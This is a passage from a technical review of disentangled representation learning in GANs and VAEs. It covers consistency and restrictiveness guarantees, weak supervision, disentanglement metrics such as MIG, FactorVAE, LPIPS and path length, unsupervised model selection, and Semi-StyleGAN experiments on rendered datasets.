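$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| e^*_I(G(z_I, z_{\setminus I})) - e^*_I(G(z_I, z'_{\setminus I})) \big\|^2 = 0.$$

They are restricted if drawing $Z_I$ again leaves all the other factors unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| e^*_{\setminus I}(G(z_I, z_{\setminus I})) - e^*_{\setminus I}(G(z'_I, z_{\setminus I})) \big\|^2 = 0.$$

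A pose code is consistent if each of its values always produces the same head angle. It is restricted if varying it changes only that angle. Disentanglement requires both properties, and the rotated code $c_1'$ has neither.

Either property can occur without the other. In one of the models that Locatello and colleagues had released, Shu and colleagues found a code that reliably set an object's colour but also changed its shape. In another model, they found a code that changed only the colour, but which colour it produced depended on the other codes.

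$C(I)$ denotes consistency, $R(I)$ denotes restrictiveness, and $D(I)$ denotes both. Shu and colleagues proved the following rules, some of which hold only if the possible combinations of factors are suitably connected.

| Rule | Consistency | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | $C(I) \Leftrightarrow R(\setminus I)$ | $R(I) \Leftrightarrow C(\setminus I)$ |
| Union | $C(I)$ and $C(J)$ imply $C(I \cup J)$ | $R(I)$ and $R(J)$ imply $R(I \cup J)$ |
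| Intersection | $C(I)$ and $C(J)$ imply $C(I \cap J)$ | $R(I)$ and $R(J)$ imply $R(I \cap J)$ |
| All factors | $C(i)$ for every $i$ is equivalent to $D(i)$ for every $i$ | $R(i)$ for every $i$ is equivalent to $D(i)$ for every $i$ |

The last rule follows from the others. Suppose portraits vary only in pose, hair colour and lighting, and that the code for each is consistent. The codes for hair colour and lighting are then also consistent as a pair, by the union rule, so the pose code is restricted, by the complement rule. Since the pose code is both consistent and restricted, it is disentangled. The same argument works for hair colour and lighting.

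### What labels and pairs guarantee

Shu and colleagues analysed three kinds of supervision. For each, a GAN learns to reproduce the images together with the additional information.

**Restricted labelling** provides the true value of some factors for each image. The discriminator receives either a real image with its label or a generated image with the code meant to represent the label.

**Match pairing** provides pairs of images that share certain factors, without giving the values of those factors. For example, it is easier to photograph different people in the same glasses than to define labels for every style of glasses. To imitate such a pair, the generator uses the same code for glasses in both images and samples all the other codes separately for each, and the discriminator evaluates the two images together.

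**Rank pairing** provides two images and a label for which one has the higher value of a factor. People can often tell which of two objects is larger without being able to measure either. Rank pairing works only for a single factor whose values have an order.

Each of these forms of supervision guarantees consistency for the supervised factors, provided the GAN matches the distribution of its training examples exactly. This holds for match pairing because the glasses are identical in every real pair, so they must also be identical in every generated pair. The two generated images share only the code for glasses, so this code must determine the glasses whatever the other codes are.

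Pairs can also differ in just one factor. Because they share all the other factors, the codes for those factors are consistent as a group. By the complement rule, the code for the changed factor is restricted.

| Supervision of one factor | Information provided | Guarantee for its code |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted labelling | Its value in each image | Consistency |
| Share pairing | Pairs in which only this factor is the same | Consistency |
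| Rank pairing | Which of two images has the higher value | Consistency |
| Change pairing | Pairs in which only this factor differs | Restrictiveness |

Applying any one of these to every factor guarantees full disentanglement.

Even perfect labels for one factor do not guarantee that changing its code leaves the other factors unchanged. Shu and colleagues give a counterexample with three factors, where $s_1$ is an angle and $(s_2, s_3)$ is a point drawn uniformly from a disc. A generator sets $s_1$ equal to $z_1$, but rotates the point $(z_2, z_3)$ by the angle $z_1$ to obtain $(s_2, s_3)$. Rotation does not change a uniform distribution on a disc, so the generated images and labels have exactly the right distribution. But if $(z_2, z_3)$ stays at (0.8, 0) while $z_1$ rises from 0 to 90 degrees, $(s_2, s_3)$ moves from (0.8, 0) to (0, 0.8). The code $z_1$ is therefore consistent, because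 fixing it fixes $s_1$, but not restricted, because changing it also changes the other two factors.

Shu and colleagues deliberately set a strict standard for these guarantees. They count supervision as sufficient only if some training method works for every data-generating process in the class they study, so a method that succeeds because its architecture happens to suit the dataset does not qualify.

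Shu and colleagues group properties that nobody can label or pair, such as the exact background of a photograph, into a nuisance variable. If every other code is consistent, those codes are disentangled from one another, but each may still affect the nuisance variable. A pose code could therefore also change the background without violating the guarantee.

### Tests with GANs

Shu and colleagues tested the theory by training GANs on five datasets: Shapes3D (the rendered rooms mentioned above), dSprites, a version of dSprites with backgrounds from a painting, photographs of small toys, and rendered cars. For most kinds of supervision they used 32 configurations, varying the discriminator's width and layers, the learning rate and the initial weights. They trained 864 models on Shapes3D alone, 768 by applying four kinds of supervision to each of six factors and 96 by combining two sets of change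 pairs.

The consistency score, which ranges from 0 to 1, compares how much a measured factor changes when the other factors are redrawn with how much it differs between two random images. A similar score measures restrictiveness. On Shapes3D, supervising a factor generally produced the highest score for that factor, as the theory predicts.

The combined sets tested the intersection rule. If one set of pairs changes factors 1 and 2, and another changes factors 2 and 3, training on both should make the code for factor 2 restricted. The results agreed with the theory in five of the six cases. Shu and colleagues traced the exception to an extra layer in the discriminator, which sometimes prevented the GAN from matching the data.

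Consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated across the 864 models, although neither implies the other and each model was trained for only one of them. Shu and colleagues conclude that the correlation must come from inductive bias. They suspect that this correlation has led other researchers to believe that labelling a factor is enough to disentangle it. Labels may often be enough in practice, but they do not guarantee disentanglement on their own.

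They also trained GANs with pairs for every factor and compared them with an unsupervised GAN and a fully labelled one. Share, change and rank pairs all consistently gave high MIG. On some datasets and metrics, the weakly supervised models beat the fully labelled GAN.

The scores measure an encoder trained after the GAN, so they are only indirect evidence about the generator. The pairs were easy to obtain because these datasets come with the value of every factor. For ordinary photographs, someone would have to find pairs that differ in exactly one respect.

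### Boxes, class labels and curricula

Shu and colleagues do not analyse FineGAN or DTLC-GAN, so applying their framework to either requires some inference. An aid is a form of supervision if it adds information about individual training images, and an inductive bias if it could be applied unchanged to any set of images.

**Bounding boxes are weak supervision.** A box marks where the object is in one photograph. Singh and colleagues assume that a detector finds the boxes for FineGAN, but detectors normally learn from boxes that people drew on other images, so the supervision comes from another dataset. FineGAN is unsupervised only in the sense that nobody labels a bird's species, shape or colouring.

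The guarantee for restricted labelling does not apply to any of FineGAN's codes. A bounding box resembles a label for an object's position and size, but none of the codes has to match it. What the parent and child codes represent depends on the number of codes and the ties between them, which are inductive biases.

FineGAN's noise vector affects the background as well as the pose, so a user who changes the vector to turn a bird may also move the leaves behind it.

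**Class labels are a form of restricted labelling.** Kaneko and colleagues trained one version of DTLC-GAN with class labels. If training matches the joint distribution of images and labels, the top code is consistent, meaning that setting it to "cat" produces a cat whatever the other codes are. By the complement rule, changing the lower codes can then alter the cat's colour or pose but cannot turn it into a dog.

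Even with this guarantee, changing the top code from "cat" to "dog" may also change the background, because the labels do not restrict the code to changing only the class. The guarantee also assumes an exact match to the data. DTLC-GAN's auxiliary classifier does not ensure this, so in practice the guarantee holds only approximately.

The labels also leave the lower codes many ways to divide a class. For example, 27 kinds of cat can be placed on the CIFAR-10 tree in $27!/(3!)^{13} \approx 8 \times 10^{17}$ ways, counting trees that differ only in branch order as one. If every kind is equally common and fully recognisable, mutual information is the same for all of them.

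**A curriculum is an inductive bias.** The schedule that adds DTLC-GAN's levels one at a time contains no information about any image, and would be the same for birds, digits or random noise. It greatly improved the order of the levels in Kaneko and colleagues' experiments, so an inductive bias can be very effective. But it cannot guarantee that the first distinction a GAN learns will be the one a user wants.

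Chrysos and colleagues' remark is therefore right about FineGAN and the labelled version of DTLC-GAN, but not about the version that Kaneko and colleagues trained on images alone. Just before the remark, Chrysos and colleagues mention the class labels as supervision for the top level, and list the curriculum alongside the inductive biases used for the lower levels. Their description of the parts therefore agrees with the test above.

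### Supervision that enters unseen

A method trained without labels can still benefit from them when people use labels to choose its settings, select its results or prepare its data.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 VAEs on seven datasets, using six methods, six strengths of the disentanglement penalty and 50 random starting points. On average, the method alone explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Including penalty strength raised this to 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. A good run with a poor penalty strength could score higher than a bad run with a good one.

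A practitioner would therefore need to recognise a good run, but the usual scores require labels. Locatello and colleagues tried several measures that need no labels, such as how accurately the model reconstructs images, and found that none was reliably related to disentanglement.

They also tested whether good settings carry over from a labelled dataset to an unlabelled one. They chose the setting that scored best with one random seed, then compared a new run with that setting to a randomly selected model. The table shows how often the new run did at least as well.

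| Score used for the comparison | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Chance would give about 50%, so labels from the same dataset help considerably, while settings borrowed from another dataset help only slightly. Locatello and colleagues conclude that selecting models without supervision remains unsolved. Their longer study, with over 14,000 models and eight datasets, reached the same conclusion. All of these models were VAEs, so the percentages may not apply to GANs, but InfoGAN's published figures for faces and chairs also relied on selecting runs.

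Information from labels can also enter through the number of codes. InfoGAN had ten categories for ten digits, and FineGAN had 200 child codes for 200 species of bird. Even the small DTLC-GAN that Kaneko and colleagues trained without labels had two branches at the top for a dataset of 4s and 5s. The number gives no information about any individual image, so by the test above it is an inductive bias. But the researchers knew the right number because other people had already sorted the images into classes.

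Choosing the number of categories can decide whether they match the classes, even though it supplies far less information than labels can. A choice from the range 1 to 1,000 provides at most $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ nats, while labelling each of 11,788 birds as one of 200 species could provide up to $11{,}788 \times \ln 200 \approx 62{,}000$ nats. Yet when Kim and Mnih gave InfoGAN two or 20 categories for MNIST instead of ten, information about the digit leaked into the other codes.

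Preparing the images can add information about each one. Singh and colleagues cropped every photograph around its bounding box. Karras and colleagues automatically aligned and cropped the faces in FFHQ, so the eyes appear in roughly the same place in every picture. Alignment removes most variation in position and size, so the generator has fewer factors to separate. It depends on where the face is in each photograph, so it counts as weak supervision by the same test as bounding boxes. This test is stricter than normal usage, in which a GAN trained on FFHQ without labels is unsupervised.

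Applied strictly, the test would count almost any collection as supervised, because even in a bird dataset someone had to decide that each picture shows a bird. It is more useful to state what people knew and where they used it, as Locatello and colleagues recommend for inductive biases and implicit supervision. Researchers can also avoid some of the dependence on full labels when choosing a model's settings. Shu and colleagues' scores for consistency and restrictiveness require only matched pairs, and in their experiments these were a workable substitute for scores that require full labels.

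## How disentanglement and control are measured

A program renders datasets such as dSprites from known factor values, so researchers can compare a model's codes with those values. Photographs don't come with these values, so for them researchers mostly measure how the generated images change when a code changes.

### The FactorVAE score

Kim and Mnih introduced this score in 2018, together with a VAE called FactorVAE, to replace an earlier score that could reach 100% even when a model missed one factor. For example, a VAE trained on dSprites got a perfect result while ignoring orientation. The earlier score relied on a classifier, which could identify the missing factor by elimination.

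The FactorVAE score asks which code stays still when a factor stays still:

1. Pick a factor, such as pose, and collect a batch of images that share its value but differ at random in everything else.
2. Run the images through the encoder, and divide each code by its standard deviation over the whole dataset.
3. Record which code varied least within the batch.
4. Repeat this many times, then assign each code to the factor that was fixed most often when that code varied least.
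5. Test the assignment on new batches. The score is the share of batches for which it gives the right factor.

*Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) used 200 images per batch, with 800 batches for the assignment and 800 for the test.

Suppose a portrait dataset has two factors, pose and hair colour, and each is fixed in 400 batches. Code 1 varies least in 380 of the pose batches and 40 of the hair-colour batches, and code 2 varies least in the rest. Code 1 is therefore matched to pose and code 2 to hair colour. This matching is correct for 380 + 360 = 740 of the 800 batches, a score of about 0.93. If the encoder instead returned the two factors rotated by 45 degrees, fixing the pose would halve the variance of both codes. Which code varied least would then be random, and the score would be about 0.5.

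Fixing a factor tests only consistency. *Relevance Factor VAE* (2019) proposed the opposite test, which varies one factor and identifies the code that changes most, and found that it agreed better with visual judgement. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, also found the original score too lenient. It gave two VAEs 0.774 and 0.751, although the second was clearly better disentangled in the images.

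### The Mutual Information Gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed a score without a classifier. For each factor $v_k$, MIG compares the code that carries the most information about it, $z_{j^{(k)}}$, with the runner-up:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j^{(k)}};v_k) - \max_{j\neq j^{(k)}} I(z_j;v_k)\Big)$$

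A factor with four equally likely values has an entropy of $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the most informative code carries 1.5 bits about the factor and the next carries 0.5, the normalized gap is $(1.5 - 0.5)/2 = 0.5$. MIG is the average of these normalized gaps over all factors. Dividing by the entropy keeps a factor with many values, such as the 32 horizontal positions in dSprites, from outweighing one with few.

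The best code alone would have scored 0.75 in this example. Chen, Li and colleagues subtract the second-best code's score because rotated codes can each carry a lot of information about the same factor. In the rotated portrait example, both codes carry equal information about pose, so the gap is zero.

MIG does not penalise a code for holding several factors. Suppose the four values of one code record two independent binary factors, and a second code is pure noise. The first code carries all the information about each factor and the second carries none, so MIG is 1, its maximum, even though the factors share a code. *FAVAE* (2019) describes this happening with simple data and leaves such cases out of its experiments.

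Locatello and colleagues describe two trained VAEs that looked about equally well disentangled, but one had a MIG of 0.66 and the other 0.33. The first model scored lower on DCI Disentanglement (0.77 against 0.94), which, unlike MIG, penalises codes for holding several factors. They recommend DCI's way of combining the measurements. They also found that scores were fairly stable with 10,000 labelled examples but much less so with 100.

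Both the FactorVAE score and MIG assume one correct list of factors. Duan and colleagues point out that colour can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. A model that learned one description would score lower if the labels used the other.

*Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) still reports the mutual information gap (MIG), with two values for each VAE: one computed from the mean of the encoder's distribution and one from codes sampled from it. Sampling noise lowers the score, so two papers' MIG values are comparable only if both use the same kind of code.

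### Scoring the generator

All these scores evaluate the encoder, which can read factors correctly from real images even if the generator ignores its code. Nie and colleagues therefore proposed two scores for the generator. They first train a separate "oracle" encoder on all the true labels. They then generate images from known codes $c$, and let the oracle estimate the factors $\hat c$ in each image:

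$$\text{MIG-gen} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(\hat c_k)}\Big(I(\hat c_{j_k};c_k) - \max_{j\neq j_k} I(\hat c_j;c_k)\Big)$$

$$\text{L2-gen} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|E_{\text{oracle}}(x^{(n)}) - c^{(n)}\big\|_2$$

In MIG-gen, $j_k$ is the factor that code $k$ affects most. The gap is therefore between two factors for the same code, so a code that changes pose and hair colour equally contributes zero. L2-gen is the average distance between the requested and the measured factors, so lower is better. It also measures whether the values have the intended meaning. If a lighting code worked backwards, so that a request for 0.2 gave 0.8, MIG-gen would not change but L2-gen would rise.

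Encoder and generator scores can differ widely. When Nie and colleagues removed the generator loss term that ties each image to its code, the encoder score, MIG, fell only from 0.812 to 0.719, while the generator score, MIG-gen, fell from 0.965 to 0.130. A study of control that reports only an encoder score therefore does not rule out this failure.

The oracle needs labels for every factor, which in practice limits both scores to rendered datasets. Its mistakes also worsen the generator's scores, and it may make more of them on generated images than on the real ones it learned from.

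### The size of the change

Chrysos and colleagues had neither an encoder nor ground-truth factors for their face and car images, so they measured how much an image changes when one code changes. They added a random number between −1 and 1 to a single code, compared the images generated before and after, and counted a larger change as better.

One of their two measures is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average difference between corresponding pixel values. The other is Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, designed to match human judgement. It passes both images, $x$ and $x'$, through a trained network and compares their features at each layer $l$ and position $p$:

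$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x') = \sum_l \operatorname{mean}_p\, \big\|w_l \odot \big(\phi_{l,p}(x) - \phi_{l,p}(x')\big)\big\|^2$$

Here $\phi_{l,p}(x)$ is the vector of features of image $x$ at layer $l$ and position $p$, scaled to unit length, and the mean is over all positions in the layer. The weights $w_l$ are fitted to human judgements about which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgements, and people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Even before the weights were fitted, features from networks trained to classify images matched human judgements 67% to 69% of the time, compared with about 63% for pixel differences and for SSIM, the score used to test DTLC-GAN.

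LPIPS measures only how different two images look, however well it matches human vision. A toy generator whose images consist of four patches illustrates the problem. The brightness of each patch is a separate factor with a standard normal distribution. One version of the generator gives each patch its own code. The other mixes four independent normal codes so that each code changes every patch, brightening some and darkening others, by half as much as a code in the first version changes its single patch. The pattern of changes keeps the patches independent, so both versions produce the same distribution of images.

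| Generator | Patch changes when one code rises by 0.4 | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| One code per patch | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 |
| Every code moves every patch | 0.2 each, up or down | 0.2 |

The fully entangled generator scores twice as high, and no other rotation of the codes would score higher. The sum of squared changes is 0.16 in both cases, so a measure based on squares would neither reward nor detect the mixing here.

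Something similar may have happened in Chrysos and colleagues' tests on cars, where removing a term meant to encourage disentanglement raised MAE from 0.271 to 0.314 and LPIPS from 0.057 to 0.069. These measures are more useful for finding codes that the generator ignores, which score zero.

### Perceptual path length

Karras and colleagues proposed perceptual path length with StyleGAN, because their baseline GAN had no encoder. They had noticed that a gradual move from one code to another can make features appear halfway that neither end has, which they took as a sign of entanglement. To measure this, they pick a random point on the path between two codes, take a tiny step $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ along it, and compute the perceptual distance $d$ between the two images:

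$$l_{\mathcal Z} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\big(G(\mathrm{slerp}(z_1,z_2;t)),\, G(\mathrm{slerp}(z_1,z_2;t+\epsilon))\big)\right]$$

The function slerp moves along an arc from $z_1$ to $z_2$, and $t$ is a random fraction of the way. In $\mathcal W$, the path is a straight line. The formula divides by $\epsilon^2$ because the distance is quadratic. The score is the average over 100,000 samples, and lower is better.

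On FFHQ, path length was 412.0 for the traditional generator and 234.0 in the $\mathcal W$ space of the final StyleGAN. Path length rose slowly late in training while FID continued to improve, so Karras and colleagues concluded that late training traded disentanglement for better images. *Disentangled Image Generation Through Structured Noise Injection* (2020) later used path length to compare its unsupervised GAN with StyleGAN on full-resolution FFHQ.

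Path length measures smoothness, and a smooth change can still involve several factors. The disentangled and rotated portrait generators have the same path length in $\mathcal Z$, because rotating the codes also rotates every path between them, and the rotated paths are just as likely. *OOGAN* (2019) raises the same objection and adds that, when path length is measured along a single code, a code that changes nothing gets the best score. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) notes that path length also reflects image quality, so a lower value may not come from better disentanglement.

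### Classifiers and human ratings

Attribute classifiers can identify what changed as well as how much. Karras and colleagues used them to compute the separability score with which they compared $\mathcal Z$ and $\mathcal W$. For each attribute, they labelled 200,000 generated faces with a classifier, kept the half it labelled most confidently, and fitted a flat boundary in latent space between faces with and without the attribute. They then measured $H(Y_i|X_i)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains when only the side of the boundary is known. The score is $\exp(\sum_i H(Y_i|X_i))$ over 40 attributes, so perfect separation gives 1. StyleGAN's score of 3.79 corresponds to a total remaining uncertainty of 1.33.

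Each boundary is fitted separately, so moving towards "glasses" may also make the face older even if the boundary scores well. Running all the classifiers before and after an edit would detect this, but only for labelled attributes.

People can judge changes that no classifier covers. They usually look at a latent traversal, a row of images in which one code changes and the others stay fixed. Kim and Mnih considered traversals useful for spotting failures but too subjective and slow for comparing methods, since a fair comparison would need many images, training runs and stages of training. Asking everyone a fixed question, as Kaneko and colleagues did for DTLC-GAN, makes the answers easier to compare. But people may still attend to different features. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, a question with no single right answer.

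### Choosing a model without labels

Two methods choose among models trained on unlabelled photographs by comparing the models with one another. This assumes that disentangled models resemble each other, while entangled models each mix the factors differently.

Duan and colleagues developed Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR) for VAEs. They train each setting from several random starting points and compare each model with others that have the same setting. For two models, they run the same images through both encoders and compute a table $R(a,b)$ of how strongly code $a$ of one is related to code $b$ of the other, ignoring sign. The score is high if every code has exactly one partner:

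$$\mathrm{UDR}_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_a+d_b}\left[\sum_b \frac{\max_a R(a,b)^2}{\sum_a R(a,b)} + \sum_a \frac{\max_b R(a,b)^2}{\sum_b R(a,b)}\right]$$

The sums cover only the codes that carry information, and the two models have $d_a$ and $d_b$ such codes. Two models with the same two codes score 1, even if the codes are in a different order. If one model's codes are rotated by 45 degrees relative to the other's, all four entries of the table are about 0.71, and the score falls to $0.5/1.41 \approx 0.35$. A model's final score is the median over its comparisons.

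Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 VAEs. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those from four label-based scores, or 0.60 when comparing models across all settings. These four scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another. However, UDR cannot recognise a single good model among bad ones, and it often favours models that find only some of the factors.

Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues proposed ModelCentrality for GANs in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality*. It uses each model in turn as a substitute for the true factors. Each model $i$ has a generator $G_i$ and an encoder $Q_i$.

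1. Generate images with $G_j$ and treat its codes as the true factors.
2. Run those images through $Q_i$ and compute the FactorVAE score, $A_{ij}$.
3. Do this for every pair of models, and average the two directions: $B_{ij} = (A_{ij} + A_{ji})/2$.
4. Average each model's similarity to all the others, and choose the model with the highest average.

If three models have pairwise similarities $B_{12} = 0.9$, $B_{13} = 0.6$ and $B_{23} = 0.5$, their average similarities to the other two are 0.75, 0.70 and 0.55, so the method selects the first model.

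Lin and colleagues trained 76 versions of InfoGAN-CR, their variant of InfoGAN, on dSprites. The table compares the models each method selected. The last column gives the average over 50 runs of a setting chosen with labels.

| Score | UDR | ModelCentrality | Setting chosen with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE score | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| MIG | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| DCI | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

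ModelCentrality did better than the labels partly because it picks one good run, while the last column averages good and bad runs. On rendered teapots, the model it selected scored 1.00 on FactorVAE and 0.53 on MIG. Its advantage was smaller for VAEs, and on dSprites the VAE selected by UDR had the higher MIG (0.40 against 0.37). Lin and colleagues attribute UDR's weakness on GANs partly to the fact that its main version detects only linear relationships between models, while two well-disentangled models need not be linearly related.

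Both methods favour models that agree with each other, which is only indirect evidence of disentanglement. If most of the 50 models mixed pose and hair colour in the same way, the most central one would mix them too.

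## How far a small number of labels goes at high resolution

In the study that introduced MIG-gen and L2-gen, Nie and colleagues measured how well StyleGAN separates factors without labels. They then measured how many labelled images it needs to nearly match a version trained with every image labelled.

### Info-StyleGAN: a factor code without labels

Info-StyleGAN applies InfoGAN's idea to StyleGAN. The generator $G$ receives a factor code $c$, with one number per factor, alongside the usual random vector $z$. Both pass through the mapping network, so the code can affect the styles at every layer. An encoder $E$, which shares all but its last layer with the discriminator, estimates the code from the generated image. A code-reconstruction loss takes the place of InfoGAN's mutual information bound:

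$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unsup}} = \mathbb{E}_{c,z}\,\|E(G(c,z)) - c\|_2$$

If the code sets the lighting to 0.2 and the encoder estimates 0.5, with every other factor correct, the loss is 0.3. Training adjusts both the generator and the encoder to reduce this loss, which has a weight of $\gamma$.

Nie and colleagues compared Info-StyleGAN with InfoGAN-CR and three VAEs on dSprites and on Isaac3D, a dataset they rendered of a robotic arm holding an object in a kitchen. For this comparison, they shrank the Isaac3D images to 128×128 pixels. One of the VAEs, $\beta$-TCVAE, comes from the paper that proposed MIG. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of MIG over four runs, and the mean FID.

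| Method | MIG, dSprites | MIG, Isaac3D | FID, Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$-VAE | 0.132 ± 0.031 | 0.231 ± 0.068 | 122.6 |
| FactorVAE | 0.175 ± 0.057 | 0.245 ± 0.034 | 305.8 |
| $\beta$-TCVAE | 0.174 ± 0.046 | 0.216 ± 0.074 | 155.4 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.270 ± 0.034 | 0.342 ± 0.139 | 80.7 |
| Info-StyleGAN, small | 0.274 ± 0.096 | 0.404 ± 0.085 | 8.1 |
| Info-StyleGAN, full size | 0.290 ± 0.098 | 0.328 ± 0.057 | 2.2 |

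Info-StyleGAN produced far better images than any of the other methods, and its average MIG was higher than that of all three VAEs. Its MIG lead over InfoGAN-CR is much less certain. The gap on dSprites is small compared with the spread between runs, and on Isaac3D InfoGAN-CR scored slightly above the full-size Info-StyleGAN. InfoGAN-CR also ran with its default settings on dSprites, where Lin and colleagues, who designed it, had reported an average MIG of 0.37 with a setting chosen using labels.

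The small network has 3.4 million parameters and the full-size one has 49 million. On Isaac3D the small network had the higher MIG (0.404 against 0.328) but the worse FID. The extra capacity improved the images without improving disentanglement. With only four runs of each network, though, the difference in MIG could be due to chance.

Nie and colleagues used progressive growing, in which a GAN first learns to generate small images and then adds layers for larger ones. On both datasets, MIG tended to be higher with this training schedule and varied less with $\gamma$.

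Even the best average, 0.404, is far below the maximum of 1. Someone also has to look at the images to find out which factor each code controls and what its values mean, though labels can provide this information.

### The three losses of Semi-StyleGAN

Semi-StyleGAN is a semi-supervised version of Info-StyleGAN. A small set $\mathcal{J}$ of real images comes with the true value of every factor, and the remaining real images have no labels. A supervised loss trains the encoder to predict the labels:

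$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\in\mathcal{J}}\,\|E(x) - c\|_2$$

The code-reconstruction loss stays as the unsupervised loss on generated images, whose codes are already known.

The third loss encourages the encoder's estimates to change smoothly from one image to another. Many semi-supervised image classifiers instead learn to give the same answer after an image has been rotated or recoloured. That would be harmful here, since rotation and colour may themselves be factors. Nie and colleagues used MixUp, which blends two images and their codes in the same proportion. They blended a labelled real image $x$, with code $c$, and a generated image $x'$, with code $c'$:

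$$\tilde{x} = \lambda' x + (1-\lambda')x', \qquad \tilde{c} = \lambda' c + (1-\lambda')c'$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sr}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|E(\tilde{x}) - \tilde{c}\|_2$$

The program draws $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 1 and sets $\lambda'$ to the larger of $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, so the real image makes up at least half of the blend. For $\lambda = 0.3$, the blend is 70% real, so if the lighting value is 1 in the real image and 0 in the generated one, the encoder should estimate 0.7.

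The networks train on different combinations of these losses. The table gives the default weights, with $\gamma$ set to 1 or 10.

| Loss | Images | Weight for the generator | Weight for the discriminator and encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN objective | Real and generated | 1 | 1, with the opposite sign |
| Supervised | Labelled real | 0 | $\gamma$ |
| Unsupervised | Generated | $\gamma$ | 0 |
| Smoothing | Blended | 1 | 1 |

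The supervised loss trains the encoder to recognise each factor but never updates the generator directly. The unsupervised loss then trains the generator to produce images from which the encoder recovers the right code. Unlabelled images are used only in the GAN objective, where they help make the generated images realistic.

### How many labelled images are enough

Nie and colleagues ran the main experiment on two rendered datasets at 512×512 pixels, Isaac3D at its full size and Falcor3D reduced from 1024×1024.

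| | Isaac3D | Falcor3D |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Kitchen with a robotic arm | Living room |
| Images | 737,280 | 233,280 |
| Factors | 9: lighting intensity and direction, object colour, shape and scale, wall colour, camera height, two arm movements | 7: lighting intensity, three lighting directions, three camera coordinates |
| Share of labels for near fully supervised scores | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Labelled images | About 1,840 | About 5,830 |

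The experiments varied the labelled share from zero (Info-StyleGAN) to 100%. At the shares in the table, both the encoder and the generator scored close to their results under full supervision.

Each labelled image needs a value for every factor, so these shares amount to about 16,600 values for Isaac3D and 40,800 for Falcor3D. Falcor3D needed about three times as many labelled images despite having fewer factors. Generator scores on Falcor3D depended strongly on whether $\gamma$ was 1 or 10, so a user with few labels would still have to choose this setting well.

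Both datasets are also unusual in that every possible combination of factor values appears exactly once, so the factors are independent of one another. In photographs of people, by contrast, age is related to hair colour, and a labelled sample of the same size may not be enough to separate the two.

Later papers have used these datasets at lower resolutions and without training on labels. In *Tripod*, Hsu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) combined three inductive biases in an autoencoder and tested it at 64×64. It scored 0.84 on Isaac3D and 0.72 on Falcor3D, where 1 means that each code contains information about only one factor. They still used label-based scores to choose which stage of each training run to report. *L-VAE* (2025) also uses Falcor3D at 64×64.

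Wang, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared several label-free methods on Falcor3D in *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models*, and the highest MIG was 0.141. Semi-StyleGAN reached 0.704 with labels for 0.5% of the images. The tests differ in resolution and procedure, but the gap is large enough to suggest that labels help a great deal on this dataset.

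### Reading factors and controlling them

Nie and colleagues changed the losses one at a time to find out what each contributes. They used labels for 0.1% of Isaac3D (about 740 images) and 0.5% of Falcor3D (about 1,170), fewer than in the main result. MIG measures the encoder, while MIG-gen and L2-gen measure the generator. Lower scores are better for L2-gen, and higher scores are better for the other two.

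| Version | Isaac3D: MIG | MIG-gen | L2-gen | Falcor3D: MIG | MIG-gen | L2-gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-StyleGAN | 0.812 | 0.965 | 0.052 | 0.704 | 0.754 | 0.205 |
| No smoothing loss | 0.765 | 0.945 | 0.072 | 0.674 | 0.632 | 0.303 |
| Unsupervised loss also trains the encoder | 0.880 | 0.888 | 0.283 | 0.643 | 0.636 | 0.346 |
| No unsupervised loss for the generator | 0.719 | 0.130 | 1.514 | 0.680 | 0.034 | 1.096 |
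| Encoder alone, labelled images | 0.731 | – | – | 0.690 | – | – |
| Encoder alone, with MixUp | 0.834 | – | – | 0.701 | – | – |

Removing the unsupervised loss from the generator eliminated control on both Falcor3D and Isaac3D. Two codes drawn at random from Isaac3D's factor values are about 1.5 apart on average, so an L2-gen of 1.514 means the images were almost unrelated to the requested codes. The encoder still predicted the factor values of real images fairly well, because it had learned from the labels.

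Nie and colleagues conclude that there may be a trade-off between reading factors and controlling them. The clearest sign comes from Isaac3D, where MIG rose from 0.812 to 0.880 but MIG-gen fell from 0.965 to 0.888 when the unsupervised loss also trained the encoder. Possibly the two networks can then converge on a code that differs from the labelled one, which would also explain the much worse L2-gen.

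The evidence for a general trade-off is weak, however. The MIG of 0.880 has a standard deviation of 0.120, which is larger than the improvement. On Falcor3D, the same change made all three scores worse. Removing the generator's unsupervised loss also lowered MIG on both datasets, so it did not improve the encoder at the generator's expense. These results show that an encoder can succeed while the generator fails, but not that improving one harms the other.

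### Celebrity faces and unfamiliar images

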